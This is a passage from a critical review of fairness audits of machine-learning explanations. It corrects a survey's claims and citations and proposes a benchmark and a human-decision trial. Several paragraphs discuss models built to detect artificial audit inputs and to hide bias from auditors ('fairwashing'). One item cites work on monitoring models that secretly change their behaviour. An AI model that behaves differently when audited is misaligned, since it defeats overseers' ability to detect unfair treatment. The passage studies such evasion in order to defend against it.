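This contradicts their own definition of fairness, which depends on a model only through its explanations. Suppose models f and h give every person the same explanation. Then for every group a and every combination r of relevant features,

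$$P\bigl(E(X;f) \in S \mid r, a\bigr) = P\bigl(E(X;h) \in S \mid r, a\bigr)$$

Both models therefore satisfy the condition or both violate it, and neither can be the unfair partner of the other.

The proposition's wording allows a looser reading, in which only the overall collections of explanations must match. One model might give explanation P to half the men and half the women, and explanation Q to everyone else. Another might give P to all the men and Q to all the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the collections are the same, but only the second model is unfair. An auditor who knows each person's sex would notice the difference, so the proposition places no limit on auditing under this reading. The words "any such method" are also too broad, because no model is unfair by this definition if the method gives everyone the same explanation.

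The claim becomes true in a limited sense if unfairness is defined by the model's behaviour, such as a gap in approval rates or a penalty for being a woman. If two models give the same answers on every input the auditor submits, any test based only on those answers gives the same result for both, even though the models may behave differently on all other inputs. Audits that use no explanations have the same limit, so it comes from the queries and not from the explanation method.

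How serious the limit is depends on the queries. A model built to deceive auditors can detect artificial applicants, but an auditor who submits real ones can estimate outcomes reliably. With random samples of 1,000 men and 1,000 women and approval rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the gap in approval rates is about 4.4 percentage points. If the measured gap is 2 points, the auditor can be confident that the true gap in the population is below 10, provided the same model serves the auditor and the public.

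Real cases may still not reveal why a model makes its decisions. Suppose every woman in the data works part-time and every man works full-time. A model that penalises women and a model that penalises part-time work then make the same decisions about every real applicant. To tell them apart, the auditor must submit an invented application from a woman who works full-time, and a model built to deceive auditors could detect that the application is artificial. AXE would give sex and working hours the same score in this example.

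*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders and colleagues, 2020) concludes that widely used explanation methods should not serve as proof of fair decisions, but it also proposes modified methods that are harder to manipulate. This conflicts with the survey's further claim that the paper proved explanation methods cannot be repaired without access to the inside of the model. The modified methods keep only the part of an explanation that concerns changes found in real data. If income and debt always rise together, for example, they discard the model's response to a rise in income alone. They require an estimate of how real data vary, which takes a lot of computation for large image collections, and they do not certify that a model is fair.

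An auditor who knows what kind of model is in use can learn much more. If the model is a weighted sum of three features and returns its scores, four well-chosen queries reveal all three weights and the constant. The auditor can then calculate the model's score for every possible applicant. The survey's claim therefore depends on the assumption that the hidden model can be arbitrarily complicated.

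In principle, an auditor with access to the inside of a model can determine what it does on untested inputs, because the weights determine every output. An auditor can read every branch of a small decision tree and confirm that it never uses sex. But for a large neural network, checking every possible input may take too much computation. Even complete access does not show whether postcode is a legitimate reason for a decision, or whether the company uses the same model on the public.

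Popoola and Sheppard give a second argument, based on causation. They note that each person belongs to one group, so nobody observes the explanation that the person would have received as a member of another. Pairs of records that differ only in sex can still show the model's direct response to sex. They cannot show indirect effects, because we cannot learn from the model what occupation or income a woman would have had if she had been a man.

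They conclude that an audit provides a "lower bound" on fairness but never a certificate. However, a lower bound on fairness would be a certificate, because it would guarantee at least that much fairness. An audit that finds a bias instead gives a lower bound on unfairness.

### Checking the survey's sources

Several of the survey's descriptions do not match the original papers, including two mentioned earlier in the discussion of gaps between groups. The most important mismatch concerns the 2020 healthcare study said to have found worse explanations for minority patients. Popoola and Sheppard cite Begley and colleagues for this, but Begley and colleagues used the Adult and COMPAS datasets and did not compare the quality of explanations between groups. Wang and colleagues describe the paper correctly, as do Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) in *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability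 and privacy.

What Begley and colleagues did was split a model's demographic parity gap into a share Φ<sub>j</sub> for each feature j, so that

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A=0] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A=1]$$

For a linear model, each share is the feature's weight times the difference between the groups' averages. If men on average earn $10,000 more and have 2 more years in the job, the bank's model gives them an advantage of 0.12, of which 0.08 comes from income and 0.04 from years in the job.

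They tested the method by retraining a model on Adult so that its output no longer depended on sex. The old and new models agreed on more than 98% of test predictions, and the gap fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points. The share for sex dropped to zero, but the shares for marital status and relationship rose, so the total still revealed the bias.

The total depends only on predictions for real people, so a model that behaves well on artificial inputs cannot hide it. But the method calculates each feature's share from artificial combinations of features, so such a model could shift the blame from sex to debt. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) adds that these shares ignore possible causal relationships between features. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) take a related approach and add a statistical test. On census income data, they traced unfairness between the sexes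 to age, working hours and marital status, using less computing time than traditional tests that resample the data.

The survey uses the supposed healthcare results as evidence that sparse data about minorities distort explanations. Without those results, the evidence for unequal explanation quality comes from studies such as those by Balagopalan and colleagues and Dai and colleagues, and neither of these two found a consistent pattern of harm to minorities.

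The survey misdescribes other works too:

- It credits Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, with attacks on explanations and a proof that detecting fairwashing is computationally hard. Their abstract announces neither. It describes a paper on research directions for monitoring models that secretly change their behaviour.
- It describes a 2023 study as showing that heat maps from image classifiers were less precise for men. The title in its reference list is *Saliency models perform best for women's and young adults' fixations*, which points to a study of where people look.
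- It lists Shamsabadi and colleagues under "detection impossibility", although they built a detector.
- It reports that Dimanov and colleagues manipulated the calculation of SHAP scores. Begley and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both explain that they changed the model.

The survey also contradicts itself about Anders and colleagues, describing their work as an impossibility proof in one passage and as specific attacks, not a universal theorem, in another. Readers can judge the formula, the axioms and the audit directly, but the survey's empirical claims need checking against the original papers.

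### Planting the faults

A single evaluation should start with faults that the researchers plant themselves, so that every test has a known right answer. Researchers can write the first models as formulas and calculate the correct attributions. Four basic cases would separate the three kinds of unfairness:

| Case | Model | Explanations | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Same rule for everyone | Correct | No fault |
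| Open bias | Takes points off women | Correct | The model is biased |
| Hidden bias | Takes points off women | The score for sex is added to debt | The model is biased and the explanations hide it |
| Unequal quality | Same rule for everyone | Correct for men, top two scores swapped for half the women | The explanations are worse for women |

GPF<sub>FAE</sub> would probably show a difference in both the open-bias and unequal-quality cases, so it could not distinguish them. A test of explanation accuracy could, because only the unequal-quality case has correct explanations for men and wrong ones for many women.

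The evaluation should then vary the type and strength of the bias. A model could penalise sex directly, penalise postcode or give debt twice the weight for women. Raising the penalty from zero to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 would show the smallest bias each test can find. The models with no penalty would show how often each test raises a false alarm. The biased models should also use income and debt, because a model that decides by sex alone is too easy to catch.

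The evaluation should include explanations that conceal bias, taken from several sources: handwritten scores, surrogates selected to look fair, and models that behave well only on artificial inputs. It should also include explanations from LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients that aren't meant to conceal anything, because these can be inaccurate too. After testing models defined by formulas, researchers can repeat the cases with trained neural networks.

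Existing benchmarks and studies supply some of these parts:

| Part | Already available | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct answers | OpenXAI's logistic regressions and GECOBench's gendered words | Planted bias in the models |
| Concealing explanations | Ten manipulated models, with public code from Rawal and colleagues | Models that combine sex or race with legitimate features |
| Controlled causes of quality gaps | Simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues | Methods other than LIME |
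| Intersecting groups | MESD | Known faults to test it on |

None of the tests covers all three kinds of unfairness. Popoola and Sheppard call the lack of a shared benchmark the easiest problem in the field to solve and estimate that a benchmark could be ready within one to two years.

### Matching and measuring noise

In simulated data, every person can have a twin who differs only in group membership. With real data, evaluators have to match people from different groups on relevant features. They should report results for at least two lists of these features, one with disputed features such as postcode and one without. If a model passes under one list and fails under the other, the disagreement is about what counts as a fair reason, and a larger sample will not resolve it.

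A permutation test that shuffles the group labels within each matched pair would show how large a gap chance can produce. With B shuffles, of which m give a gap at least as large as the real one,

$$p = \frac{m+1}{B+1}$$

An evaluation with more tests needs more shuffles per test. Nine models, four explanation methods and five measures make 180 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/180, or about 0.00028. A test needs at least 3,599 shuffles to reach that threshold, so 10,000 would be enough.

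The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when many tests use the same people. A better correction applies each shuffle to all the tests on a dataset, puts the measures on a common scale and records the largest gap. A gap in the unshuffled data is significant if it exceeds 95% of those largest gaps. Shuffling does not account for randomness in training, so researchers should also train each neural network about 20 times and report how often the gap favours the same group.

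### Effect sizes and tolerances

A p-value does not show whether a gap is large enough to matter. Researchers should report each gap in its own units, such as percentage points of fidelity, and set a tolerance in advance. If the tolerance is 5 points, they should call two groups' explanations equally good only when the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5.

Suppose fidelity is about 90%. With 1,000 people per group, a 90% interval extends about 2.2 points on either side of the measured gap, so a gap of 2 points would qualify. With 100 people per group, the interval extends about 7 points on either side, so even a gap of zero would not qualify. A non-significant result from a small test should therefore count as "unknown" rather than "fair".

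The measures also need the corrections described earlier, such as comparing each explanation with a random ranking for the same person. Otherwise, even perfect explanations can produce a gap.

### Intersecting groups

Testing sex and race separately can miss a large gap between groups defined by both. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women are groups of equal size, and a surrogate agrees with a model on all Black men and white women but on only 80% of Black women and white men. Fidelity is then 90% for each sex and each race, so neither comparison shows a gap.

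Balagopalan and colleagues left out intersecting groups because the samples would have been too small. MESD deals with small samples by pulling each group's score S<sub>g</sub> towards the average S̄ of people with the same true outcome:

$$\tilde S_g = \alpha S_g + (1-\alpha)\bar S, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n_g}{n_g+\lambda}$$

Here n<sub>g</sub> is the number of people in the group, and a larger λ pulls the group's score more strongly toward the overall average. This reduces noise but can also conceal a real problem. If we apply the formula to fidelity with λ = 50 and an overall average of 93%, a group of ten people with a score of 70% gets an adjusted score of 89%, which shrinks its shortfall from 23 points to 4. The evaluation should therefore report the original score and its interval next to the adjusted score.

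Estimating a fidelity of 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 people. If a group makes up 0.5% of the population, a random sample would need about 28,000 people to include 140 from that group. Researchers can generate enough cases in a simulation, but with real data they would have to recruit more people from small groups.

### A trial of human decisions

The final part should measure whether unfair explanations lead people to make worse decisions. Researchers could randomly assign loan officers to see no explanations, correct explanations, explanations that are less accurate for women, or explanations that hide a planted bias. Each officer would decide whether to follow the model's advice. A separate group of auditors would see the same material and judge whether the model is biased. Because the researchers would know the right answers, they could count errors for each group of applicants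 instead of asking only whether the explanations seem fair.

The trial also needs to vary the style of explanation. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) showed four styles to more than 160 online workers. Some styles were better at revealing problems throughout a model, others at revealing unfair treatment in particular cases. The workers' existing views about algorithms also affected their reactions. The trial should therefore include both kinds of problem and record participants' views beforehand.

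A single evaluation would have to be fairly large. Suppose officers normally misjudge 20% of applicants, and less accurate explanations raise the rate to 25% for women only. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change in the gap between men and women, researchers would need about 2,100 decisions about each sex under each of the two conditions they compare. If every officer judged 20 men and 20 women, that would take at least 105 officers per condition, and more if explanations influence some officers much more than others.
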